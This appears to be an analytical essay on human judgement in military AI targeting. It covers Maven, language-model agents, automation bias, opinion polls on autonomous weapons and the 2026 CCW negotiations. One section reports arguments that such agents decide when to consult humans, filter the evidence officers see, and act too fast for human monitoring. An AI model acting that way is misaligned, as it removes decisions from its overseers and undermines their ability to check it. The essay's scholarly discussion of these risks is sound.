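The American military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps staff to identify targets. Before the war with Iran, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with a staff of twenty. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, those twenty people performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each target received about a hundredth as much human time with Maven. The 2003 cell spent some of its time copying and passing on data, so the time spent on judgement may have fallen by much less.

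The evidence about the war itself comes mostly from the press. Citing a March 2026 Bloomberg report, Kahn and colleagues write that the United States "reportedly" used Maven extensively in Iran. By that account, senior commanders received in minutes information that had once taken hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Commanders could use the time saved to let officers think longer about each target or to attack more targets. The number of strikes does not show which happened.

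*The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault for a strike on an Iranian school. Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI had played a part. Their question is reasonable, but neither the finding of fault nor the use of Maven elsewhere in the war shows that software proposed the school as a target. To find out, investigators would need to know what the officer saw on her screen, how long she looked at it, and what else she could have checked. Investigators in the Patriot inquiries had to ask much the same questions about a system with far simpler software.

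### Agents that decide before the officer does

Maven and Lavender, as the press describes them, put a result in front of a person. Software agents built on large language models may settle more of the question before she sees anything. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic argues that four features make such agents useful to an army and also take decisions away from its people:

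- **Initiative.** The agent can send a drone for another look without asking anyone, and it decides when to consult a human.
- **Interpretation.** It can combine a video of four vehicles, a patrol's report of a "small convoy" and an intercepted request for fuel for six trucks, and judge whether the mismatch matters.
- **Pursuit of goals.** Told to keep control of the air over a sector, it sets its own smaller tasks and reorders them when a new radar track appears.
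- **Memory.** It may treat a quiet area as dangerous because a similar pattern came before an ambush. An officer who does not know this may be unable to tell insight from error.

A military officer may still give final approval for the strike. Davidovic compares this officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police officer's choice of evidence explains the charge.

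Davidovic considers two other places for human judgement. People design and test the agent, but their intentions are too remote to explain why it picked a particular truck. People could also monitor the agent as it works, but it takes too many steps too quickly for anyone to follow, so they would need another AI to watch it. They would then be judging whether the second AI worked rather than whether the truck was a lawful target.

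Her comparison with the prosecutor convincingly shows where the error began, but it also suggests a remedy. Many legal systems require the police to disclose evidence that helps the accused. An army could likewise require an agent to keep everything it discarded and to present the best case against its own recommendation. An officer could use that material in ten minutes but not in 20 seconds.

Commanders relied on other people to select information for them long before AI. A general in 2003 saw only a fraction of what his 2,000 staff had examined, but he could ask an analyst why she had trusted one source over another, and she could be held accountable for her choice. A language model can produce a fluent reply to that question, but the reply may not describe what led to its choice. A lower error rate could make up for that if human judgement is meant to ensure safety, but not if it is meant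 to ensure that someone is accountable for the choice.

### Strengthening the human role or relying on it less

The evidence supports several ways to improve supervision. Green cites experiments in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the program's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants all did this, so their results may understate automation bias in a control room where the recommendation appears first. Armies could require officers to make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. They could also limit how many targets an officer reviews in an hour, and train officers on cases in which the software fails. The cadets' results are some evidence that training can work.

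These measures take time, which an enemy may not allow. A Patriot crew facing a real missile cannot make its own preliminary decision first and then discuss the software's. For such weapons, Hawley's history suggests putting more effort into choosing the operating mode and the rules for switching it on, which people can consider before an attack.

Davidovic would rely less on human judgement. She thinks a ban on these agents in targeting is unrealistic, and that insisting on nominal human approval is "window-dressing" that distracts from better protections. She recommends tougher testing, including tests of people and machines together, and safeguards that the language model cannot reinterpret. Where human judgement is still used, she wants limits on how far removed it can be from the result.

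This fits a performance claim well. The danger is that an army will follow the advice to remove an officer from the process but neglect the advice on testing, because removing the officer saves time immediately, while testing costs money and may delay a weapon. The Government Accountability Office has already found gaps in the Pentagon's plans for monitoring its AI.

People who believe that some decisions must stay human in principle can rely less on testing, but a quick human approval does not satisfy them either if nobody has examined the evidence. They should be more troubled by the findings on automation bias than people who care only about accuracy, and more willing to accept slower reviews.

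Both groups could use the same test. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of bags to see whether screeners notice them. An army could plant false targets among those an officer reviews, with the launch order disabled, and record how many she rejects. If she approves nearly all of them, her commanders should give her more time and better evidence. If they don't, they should stop counting her approval as a safeguard and put the system through the review required for autonomous weapons.

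## What the public and military officers think must stay human

Partly because the Martens clause refers to the public conscience, campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite polls in which most people oppose such weapons. Early pollsters did find opposition, but they did not ask whether people would still object to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than one under human control. When researchers asked Americans this in 2022, most preferred the autonomous weapon.

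### The early polls

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans to test Human Rights Watch's claim that the idea of "killer robots" revolts the public. She recalls in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that a majority opposed such weapons and that people who were unsure tended to favour caution.

The polling company Ipsos then polled people internationally on behalf of campaigners. In late 2018, 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons, 22 per cent supported them and 17 per cent were unsure, according to *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of…* (2019). Opposition reached 78 per cent in Turkey, while half of Indian respondents were in favour. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) again reported 61 per cent opposed, across 28 countries.

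Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons. Two-thirds said the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and 54 per cent worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, according to Stop Killer Robots' *61% opposed to the development of Killer Robots* (2019). That two-thirds is about 40 per cent of everyone polled. Taken at face value, they were objecting in principle. But the statement was easy to agree with, because Ipsos had not told them about a case in which human control would lead to more civilian deaths.

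Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, found that Americans were less opposed to autonomous weapons when told the weapons offered a military advantage over the alternatives. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which support was 41 per cent for an offensive weapon that worked no better than existing ones and 61 per cent for a more effective weapon that protected American soldiers. Support also rose when other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons.

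Carpenter objected to using these results to measure the public conscience. Her objection is reasonable, because people may accept something they think is wrong if told that their own soldiers will otherwise die. But governments face that choice too, and they can learn little about what voters would tolerate from a poll that leaves it out.

### Moral decisions in four fields

Someone who opposes autonomous weapons in a poll may simply dislike weapons. A 2018 paper by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, avoided this problem by comparing war with driving, law and medicine. Its nine studies found that in all four fields, people were averse to letting machines make decisions with moral consequences, partly because they thought machines can neither fully think nor feel.

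The aversion remained even when the machine's decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray also tried limiting the machine to giving advice, making it seem more capable of feeling, and describing it as more expert. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

This looks like Weizenbaum's objection, which was also about what a machine is and allowed that its answers might be right. But it depends on a belief about machines, and that belief can change. In 2018 few people had held a long conversation with a program. Someone who now feels that a chatbot understands her may stop objecting without learning anything about how accurate it is. So even an objection that better performance doesn't remove can weaken as the technology develops.

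### A drone that makes fewer mistakes

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested the effect of error rates in a June 2022 experiment with 999 American adults. Participants read about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander was choosing between two drones to attack a suspected training camp in a village. A human pilot would pick one drone's target, and a computer program would pick the other's.

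Each participant read one of five versions. The first gave no error rates. In the second, both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. The third was the same, except that officers would also be held accountable for unlawful deaths. In the last two, the piloted drone was more likely to make such a mistake, modestly in one version and much more in the other.

When participants were given no error rates, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. The odds ratios in the article imply that this share rose to about 13 per cent when the risks were equal, about 60 per cent when the autonomous drone was modestly safer and about 65 per cent when it was much safer. A modest advantage in accuracy therefore changed the choice of nearly half the participants. The further increase with a larger advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

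A separate survey of 300 Americans helps to explain the low starting figure. Respondents estimated that an autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a piloted one. When a poll gives no error rates, its results partly reflect this assumption. The assumption is only part of the explanation, because people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the pilot.

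The promise that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no detectable difference, perhaps because it was unconvincing. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but they were no more likely than the others to reject the drone. The responsibility gap does not seem to have turned these Americans against the weapon, though Sparrow's argument about responsibility does not depend on its popularity.

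A month after the main experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 836 of the same participants questions about dignity, including one about a prison that would use an autonomous machine to execute people. Participants who cared more about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many seemed willing to set this concern aside if the drone was even modestly safer.

Few people used the philosophers' vocabulary. In the survey of 1,037, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between the two kinds of drone, but 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to. One participant in the main experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Campaigners appealing to this intuition may do better to avoid the word "dignity".

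The same team and Anja Dahlmann later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

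### Nine countries in 2026

Autonomous weapons are only one military use of AI, and people may judge other uses differently. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people online between late January and early March 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses were on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses involved lethal force and three did not. Each set of three included one use that supported decisions, one that was meant to keep a person in the loop and one that was autonomous.

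The first column below is the simple average of the nine national means. The last row shows agreement with a general statement, also on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Nine countries | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find supply routes in satellite images (non-lethal, support) | 5.27 | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommend evacuation routes (non-lethal, in the loop) | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications (non-lethal, autonomous) | 5.10 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
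| Identify targets for future air strikes (lethal, support) | 5.05 | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggest attacks during combat (lethal, in the loop) | 4.92 | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention (lethal, autonomous) | 4.51 | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 |
| Agreement that machines must not make life-and-death choices unless people control them | 6.00 | 6.13 | 6.05 | 5.49 |

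Moving from non-lethal to lethal decision support lowers the average by 0.22 points. Moving from decision support to autonomy in non-lethal uses lowers it by 0.17. Making both changes lowers it by 0.76, nearly twice the sum of the separate effects. People therefore object most when a machine both acts alone and kills. The comparison is rough, because a single task represents each combination and people may like evacuation routes for other reasons.

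The last two rows are hard to reconcile. On average, people agreed strongly that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, yet everywhere except Britain the average rating for a system that destroys enemy units by itself was above the midpoint. The survey's wording may explain some of this, since "defense system" may suggest a shield against invaders and "enemy units" may suggest tanks more than people. Some respondents may also think, as Wood would, that an officer who switches the system on has control of it.

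The ratings probably overstate support somewhat, because they leave out people who said they could not assess a use. In France, 28.5 per cent said this about all six uses. People with stronger objections in principle were more likely to rate none of the uses.

Jungherr and colleagues also tested whether a belief that some tasks must stay human predicts views of military AI. They measured this belief by agreement with the statement in the table and two others, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. After they adjusted for other attitudes, the belief had almost no connection with average support for the six uses. General optimism about AI was the strongest predictor. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of AI's perceived benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support. Willingness to use military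 force was second, at 0.17.

The belief that some tasks must stay human predicted opposition only to the autonomous lethal system. Respondents whose objection in principle was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above average rated the system about 0.17 points lower, while those equally far above average in optimism about AI rated it 0.74 points higher. The belief therefore helps to explain opposition to the lethal system, but much less than optimism about AI does, and it hardly helps to explain views of targeting software.

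People who saw greater risks from AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps these respondents thought their own country could not do without something so powerful. The survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot show whether this or any other attitude caused their support.

### Objections that fade and objections that remain

A moral objection to autonomous weapons is not necessarily an objection in principle. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) sort people by whether they hold a moral conviction about the weapons and by whether they care about the weapons' inherent nature or their results. Moral conviction was common in two American surveys, but some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. For example, someone who is morally outraged by the thought of a robot shooting a child may support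 using the robot if she learns that soldiers shoot more children.

The drone experiment gives a rough idea of the size of each group. Without information, 93 per cent chose the pilot, but only about 35 per cent did so when the autonomous drone was much safer. So well over half of Americans like those in the sample seem to drop their preference for a human when the machine performs better, as they should if it rests on a claim about performance.

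The remaining 35 per cent are harder to interpret, because some may believe that only people should decide to kill, while others may have doubted the error rates. The experiment also undercounts people who object in principle to machines killing, because someone can think that a machine wrongs the people it kills and still choose the machine to spare a village. That person treats the wrong as one serious reason among others, and might support a ban if the machine were only as accurate as a pilot.

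*Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) found that expected civilian casualties most affected Americans' support for different types of weapon, but that people also relied heavily on their feelings about the type of weapon.

### Officers and the public

*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public did. Opposition was highest among active-duty troops. A survey of the general population reaches few such troops, and those it reaches may not be officers. The result still counts against the idea that only people who know nothing about war object to these weapons.

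Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, later surveyed officers at American war colleges, which prepare them for senior posts. He reported in 2024 that they trusted AI-enabled military technology more if it was precise, served a non-lethal purpose and remained under human supervision. Their trust also depended on whether it protected civilians and troops, helped the mission and came under international rules.

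Most of these conditions concern performance, and an engineer could try to meet them. Supervision is more ambiguous, because an officer may want it either because it catches errors or because he thinks command belongs to people. Officers may differ most clearly from the public in asking for more evidence before they trust a system, as the West Point cadets did. But Lushenko's officers and the Americans who chose between drones answered different questions, so their answers do not show which group is more willing to let a machine kill.

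### From opinion to government policy

Governments often act against majority opinion on autonomous weapons. In the 2018 poll, 52 per cent of Americans, 59 per cent of Russians and 74 per cent of South Koreans opposed these weapons, but all three governments declined to support negotiations on a treaty, according to Amnesty International USA. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reported that almost three in four people across ten European countries wanted their governments to work for a ban. Neither poll shows how many people would change their vote over the issue.

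Public opinion can still have some influence. Chu and Recchia found in 2022 that seeing poll results changed senior politicians' views on international issues, and Lin-Greenberg found in 2021 that public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. But a survey experiment on drones measures what the public would prefer a commander to do. A defence minister also has to consider allies, rivals, budgets and secret test results, and a survey of voters can't show how much weight she gives each.

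The researchers also told participants the error rates of both drones, which voters seldom know. The researchers had no commercial interest in either drone, but in a real dispute the figures would probably come from the army that wants the drone or the company that makes it. The 2022 results suggest that a claim of slightly better accuracy could win over many opponents, even if no one outside the army had checked it.

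## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

The parties to the CCW spent twelve years in Geneva looking for wording on the human role that governments could accept even if they disagreed about why a person should decide. On the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, they agreed that the lawful use of autonomous weapons requires "control and human judgment". In November, they gave themselves two more years to turn this and other agreed points into an instrument.

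### From expert meetings to a drafting mandate

In 2013 the parties asked for an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The meeting took place in May 2014. In 2016 the parties set up the GGE, which decides by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, none of which banned any weapon. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people must remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use is lawful, but it may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. Both governments that wanted a person to approve every strike and those content with careful testing could accept this.

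At the review conference of December 2021, a majority wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal got little support. The conference agreed only to ten more days of talks.

In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE the more definite task of formulating, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). An element might become a treaty clause, a line in a political declaration, or nothing at all. Austria, which wanted a treaty, and Türkiye, which did not, could therefore work on the same text. But delegations could also object to a word merely because it sounded like treaty language.

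The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it over two and a half years.

### Three versions of the human role

Many delegations had originally asked for "meaningful human control". The GGE's *Rolling Text* of 18 December 2025 instead used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which people would need to exercise so that the weapons' use and effects complied with international law. It was unclear from the start how much this required. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the chair had asked delegations whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selected a target.

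In his July 2026 draft, the chair dropped "context-appropriate" from the main phrase and explained that human judgement and control need not mean constant direct control. On 1 September, the second day of the group's last session, he proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment".

The adopted report appears to keep the reversed order. The UN transcript of 4 September shows that Türkiye's delegate used it a few hours before the group adopted the report. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, shows that the chair and the American delegate used it the following week when they described the result. The requirement was in paragraph 36 of the July draft but is probably in paragraph 35 of the adopted report, because the chair deleted an earlier paragraph on 3 September.

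The group finished after midnight but had agreed to stop the clock, so the chair dates the adoption to 4 September. Before the text was public, the Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 parties had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The table compares the three versions. Its last column draws on the chair's summary, other delegates' statements and Human Rights Watch's account of the cuts.

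| | December 2025 draft | Summer 2026 drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control", reversed on 1 September | "Control and human judgment" |
| Form of control | Depends on context | Need not be constant and direct | Direct or indirect |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" for them | Mentioned | Cut |
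| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | Mentioned | Cut |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not named | Required | Cut |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | States to refrain | Deleted on 3 September | Absent |
| Restriction to military objects | Listed as a measure | Removed by July | Apparently not restored |
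| System changes its own mission significantly | Only with human intervention | Only if a person makes or authorises the change | Limit apparently cut |

Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Unlike some of the other material cut, predictability was not in the December draft, so removing it undid an improvement made during 2026. The ICRC had valued the July wording because it put into practice the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

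Part of that idea remains. According to the chair, people must still be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. But an officer may understand roughly what a munition will do in a valley and still be unable to find out afterwards why it hit one truck and not another, which traceability and explainability would have made easier.

The limit on changes to the mission seems to have been dropped in the final hours. Türkiye was still commenting on it on 4 September, but a week later France listed it among the points missing from the report. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. If a commander approves a ten-minute search of 4 square kilometres, and the munition finds nothing and widens the area by itself, her judgement before launch no longer covers what it may attack.

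The clause drew reasonable objections. Türkiye wanted weapons to be free to navigate and protect themselves within limits a person had already authorised, and a drone should be able to fly around a storm without further approval. The clause should have exempted such changes and kept the limit for targets, area and time.

The chair deleted the December draft's paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he said some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while he feared that "should" would water down existing obligations. The group lost the rule partly because it was not supposed to be writing a treaty.

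Human Rights Watch also says the final text covers only the law of war, and no longer all international law. That may overstate the loss. The chair described the human role as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is close to wording the United States had suggested. Norway thought the American wording would still cover human rights law as far as it applies in war. But the chair's wording would not protect protesters from police use of autonomous weapons, and the ICRC had warned that weapons built to attack people could spread to policing.

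### What the word order allows

"Human" naturally applies to both nouns in "human judgement and control" but only to "judgment" in "control and human judgment", so under the second wording something other than a person might exercise the control.

Israel supported the reversal, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 1 September. The Israeli delegate said the older phrase could make people think that someone must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Britain added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses.

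Pakistan replied that people set the search area, duration and target profile, and can still switch the weapon off. Its delegate warned that the new word order could suggest that a machine controls itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise wanted the word "human" to apply to both judgment and control.

A statement by Finland's delegate supports this worry. She said that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off an attack, but that the "self-control" of an autonomous system could still abort it. Such a feature could save lives, but if it counts as the control that the text requires, a more capable machine will need less human control, and a phrase meant to protect the human role will weaken it.

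The chair reduced this danger by adding that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly. Greece accepted the reversal for that reason, and French and Italian descriptions of the adopted report suggest that it includes the addition. If so, word order matters less than how much "indirectly" allows. Sri Lanka called that word a legal loophole because it would let programming before the mission replace supervision during it.

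The delegations also disagreed about what people must be able to do after launch. Under the chair's wording of 1 September, people could exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the attack's expected effects, that the weapon's use will be lawful. Norway objected that this made one judgement before activation sound sufficient, although the law requires constant care as circumstances change. Pakistan pointed out that a state could satisfy the condition by judging in good faith, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation.

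The two wordings would place different duties on the commander whose munition searches farmland for radars. If the enemy tows a radar into a schoolyard 80 minutes after launch, she has still met the chair's wording, provided her judgement at launch was sound. Under Ireland's wording, she would need a way to respond to such a change, perhaps a radio link, or, without one, a search short enough for her first judgement to remain valid.

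Singapore's delegate answered that Ireland's proposal seemed to require constant control, which he said contradicts the idea of autonomy. He gave the example of an air-defence system that has seconds to stop an incoming threat. Norway read the proposal more modestly, as saying that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment.

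Norway's reading answers Singapore's point quite well, since a crew with four seconds has no time for a new judgement and the law cannot require one. It helps the commander less, because she still has to work out how long a munition may search before the law requires her to look again, and none of the drafts gives a figure.

### Duties or examples

The drafts also listed practical measures, such as limiting a weapon's targets and where and how long it operates, and keeping the ability to deactivate it. Governments disagreed about whether a commander must take all of these measures or may choose among them.

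The ICRC insisted that all the measures were necessary for autonomous weapons. Its delegate argued that they were already a minimum, because they set no maximum area or time and often required only that the user be able to do something. Australia said it could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances. Israel wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate", which would make them optional.

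Norway praised the chair's introduction to the list because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan preferred to make them mandatory, but said that if the group could not do so, it should not make them optional either. This ambiguity is a sensible way to keep 128 governments in the negotiations, but it leaves a commander without guidance on whether to limit a search to one hour.

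States disagreed even about the details of the list. The December draft included a limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself, but the chair's rewrite left the limit out. Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway and Nigeria wanted the limit back, because requiring new authorisation after, say, three attacks is a simple way to keep a weapon's actions close to what its commander intended.

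The American position was more mixed than its critics suggest. The United States said it is always necessary to use the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assess its expected effects, and limit harm to civilians. Its delegate even found the chair's draft too weak because it said people "can" limit a weapon's effects, when the law requires them to do so where necessary.

The United States would have required measures to cancel an attack or intervene only "to the extent feasible". It also objected to requiring deactivation "in a timely manner", and proposed instead that forces deactivate a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer serves the military purpose for which they activated it. Under that wording, an army that still wanted enemy radars destroyed could leave a munition searching for them until its fuel ran out.

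### What governments thought the human role was for

The disputes over wording arise largely because states want people involved for different reasons. Australia said control and human judgement are a means of complying with the law of war, not a separate legal obligation. Israel wanted the text to state the lawful outcome and leave open how people reach it. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal standard, and said the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

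These positions come close to a performance claim, that very little human involvement is enough if the weapon can still comply with the law. The American position does too, and it resembles the flexible standard in Directive 3000.09. Israel's delegate reported that the United States wanted people to weigh the relevant factors in good faith, using the information reasonably available at the time.

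Pakistan made the best reply to this approach by distinguishing care, which is how a person behaves, from capacity, which is the ability to act. A commander may study every photograph she has and still be unable to stop the weapon if the photographs turn out to be old. The American emphasis on good faith is fair when a court decides whether to punish her, but it does not protect the people in the schoolyard.

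Under Russia's approach, each state would decide what form human control takes, so a state could keep reducing the human role as the machines improve.

China's delegate said human control should be at the core of the text and preferred the older word order. But China wanted to delete the references to the duration, area and scale of an operation and keep only the reference to types of target, objecting that the proposed limits would not suit every battlefield. In 2021 Human Rights Watch had listed China as supporting a ban only on using the weapons, which would still let countries develop and build them.

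Supporters of stricter rules gave several reasons, not all of which depend on how well machines perform. Sri Lanka said machines cannot do the reasoning needed to recognise a surrender or judge proportionality. Better software might disprove that claim, at least for surrender. Sri Lanka also argued that war crimes require human intent and knowledge, so courts would struggle to convict a commander for an algorithm's failure. That argument would still apply even if such failures became rare. Panama made a similar point about responsibility and warned against crossing a moral red line.

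The December draft gave some support to the in-principle view. Under the draft, the law of war imposes duties on states and people, "not on machines", and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The arguments from dignity, which the Holy See makes most consistently, received less support. After the reference to ethics was removed, the Martens clause was the most obvious place left in the text for those arguments. The drafts repeated the clause, and Armenia singled it out as important.

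The ICRC had a more precise view of control than most governments. Its delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. In the ICRC's view, states should prohibit any kind of autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can control in this way, and restrict the rest.

This explains why the ICRC's August working paper proposed a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that a person sets off by presence, proximity or contact. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines defines those mines in almost the same words. The wording would therefore let negotiators build on a rule that most states have already accepted for a much simpler weapon.

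The July draft did not contain this ban, and the ICRC was still asking for it in November. Even so, the ICRC had told governments that the draft was a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. That was a reasonable gamble, because insisting on the ban in September could have destroyed the consensus. But any later group working by consensus will face the same opponents.

### How many states want a treaty

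Reports of support for a treaty since September 2025 range from 42 states to 163, mostly because they count different things.

| When | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiating in the CCW on the basis of the rolling text |
| Autumn 2025 | 156 | A General Assembly committee resolution on completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| August 2026 | Over 70, including 66 CCW parties | Moving to negotiations based on the text |
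| September 2026 | 76, including 70 CCW parties | Moving to negotiations on binding rules |
| October 2026 | 163 | A General Assembly committee resolution in favour of negotiating an instrument |
| November 2026 | About 100 | Binding rules within a fairly short time |

The first figure comes from Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs Into Details of Elements* (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported the 156 votes. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records that the full Assembly adopted that resolution on 1 December. The August count comes from Stop Killer Robots (2026), and the September count comes from Human Rights Watch.

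The ICRC gave the figure of 163 in a statement quoted by A News. The estimate of about 100 comes from Khaama Press, which relayed a Reuters report on the November conference.

The General Assembly figures show broad sympathy, but a vote for a resolution commits a government to little. The count of 76 is a better measure of who was ready to negotiate on the existing text. Seventy of the 76 are parties to the CCW, or 55 per cent of its 128 members. That is a majority, but the convention decides by consensus, so a single member can block an agreement.

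### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the agreed elements. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument.

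At the preparatory meeting in September, the United States had asked for a multi-year mandate, with more sessions and expert subgroups to work out how existing law applies. India also wanted more time to deliberate. Austria answered that another round of discussion would resolve nothing. Panama proposed that the group meet for at most five days if the new mandate merely repeated the old one.

Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed that the GGE would spend two years developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties replaced it with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relayed the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

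Accounts of who blocked a stronger mandate mostly agree. RTS named the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement, and Reuters added Israel. According to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), the Associated Press reported that advocates blamed major military powers including Russia and the United States. These accounts may leave out some opponents, because a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet once another has blocked it.

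The change of verb matters less than the campaigners' disappointment suggests, since no mandate could have forced Russia or the United States to accept a treaty. Its main drawback is that delegations can keep rejecting firm language on the grounds that they are not negotiating a treaty, as some did with "shall" in September. The new task still goes further than the old one, because the group must now produce an instrument rather than just a set of elements for one.

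Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. She also regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention's existing rules. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, expected the next two years to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

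The ICRC said governments had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

The group must still decide whether to ban weapons that target people and whether the practical measures are mandatory. It must also decide when people have to review a weapon that has changed since its last test, a question that both France and the United States wanted more work on. It also has to recommend a legal form that no party will block.

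If it fails, supporters could write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. South Africa, which wants binding negotiations, warned that splitting the talks would deepen divisions, and Russia called other forums counterproductive. Only willing states would have to agree to a separate treaty, and it could include the ban the ICRC wants on weapons aimed at people. But it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined, and they would have little reason to join a treaty stricter than the one they had just refused.
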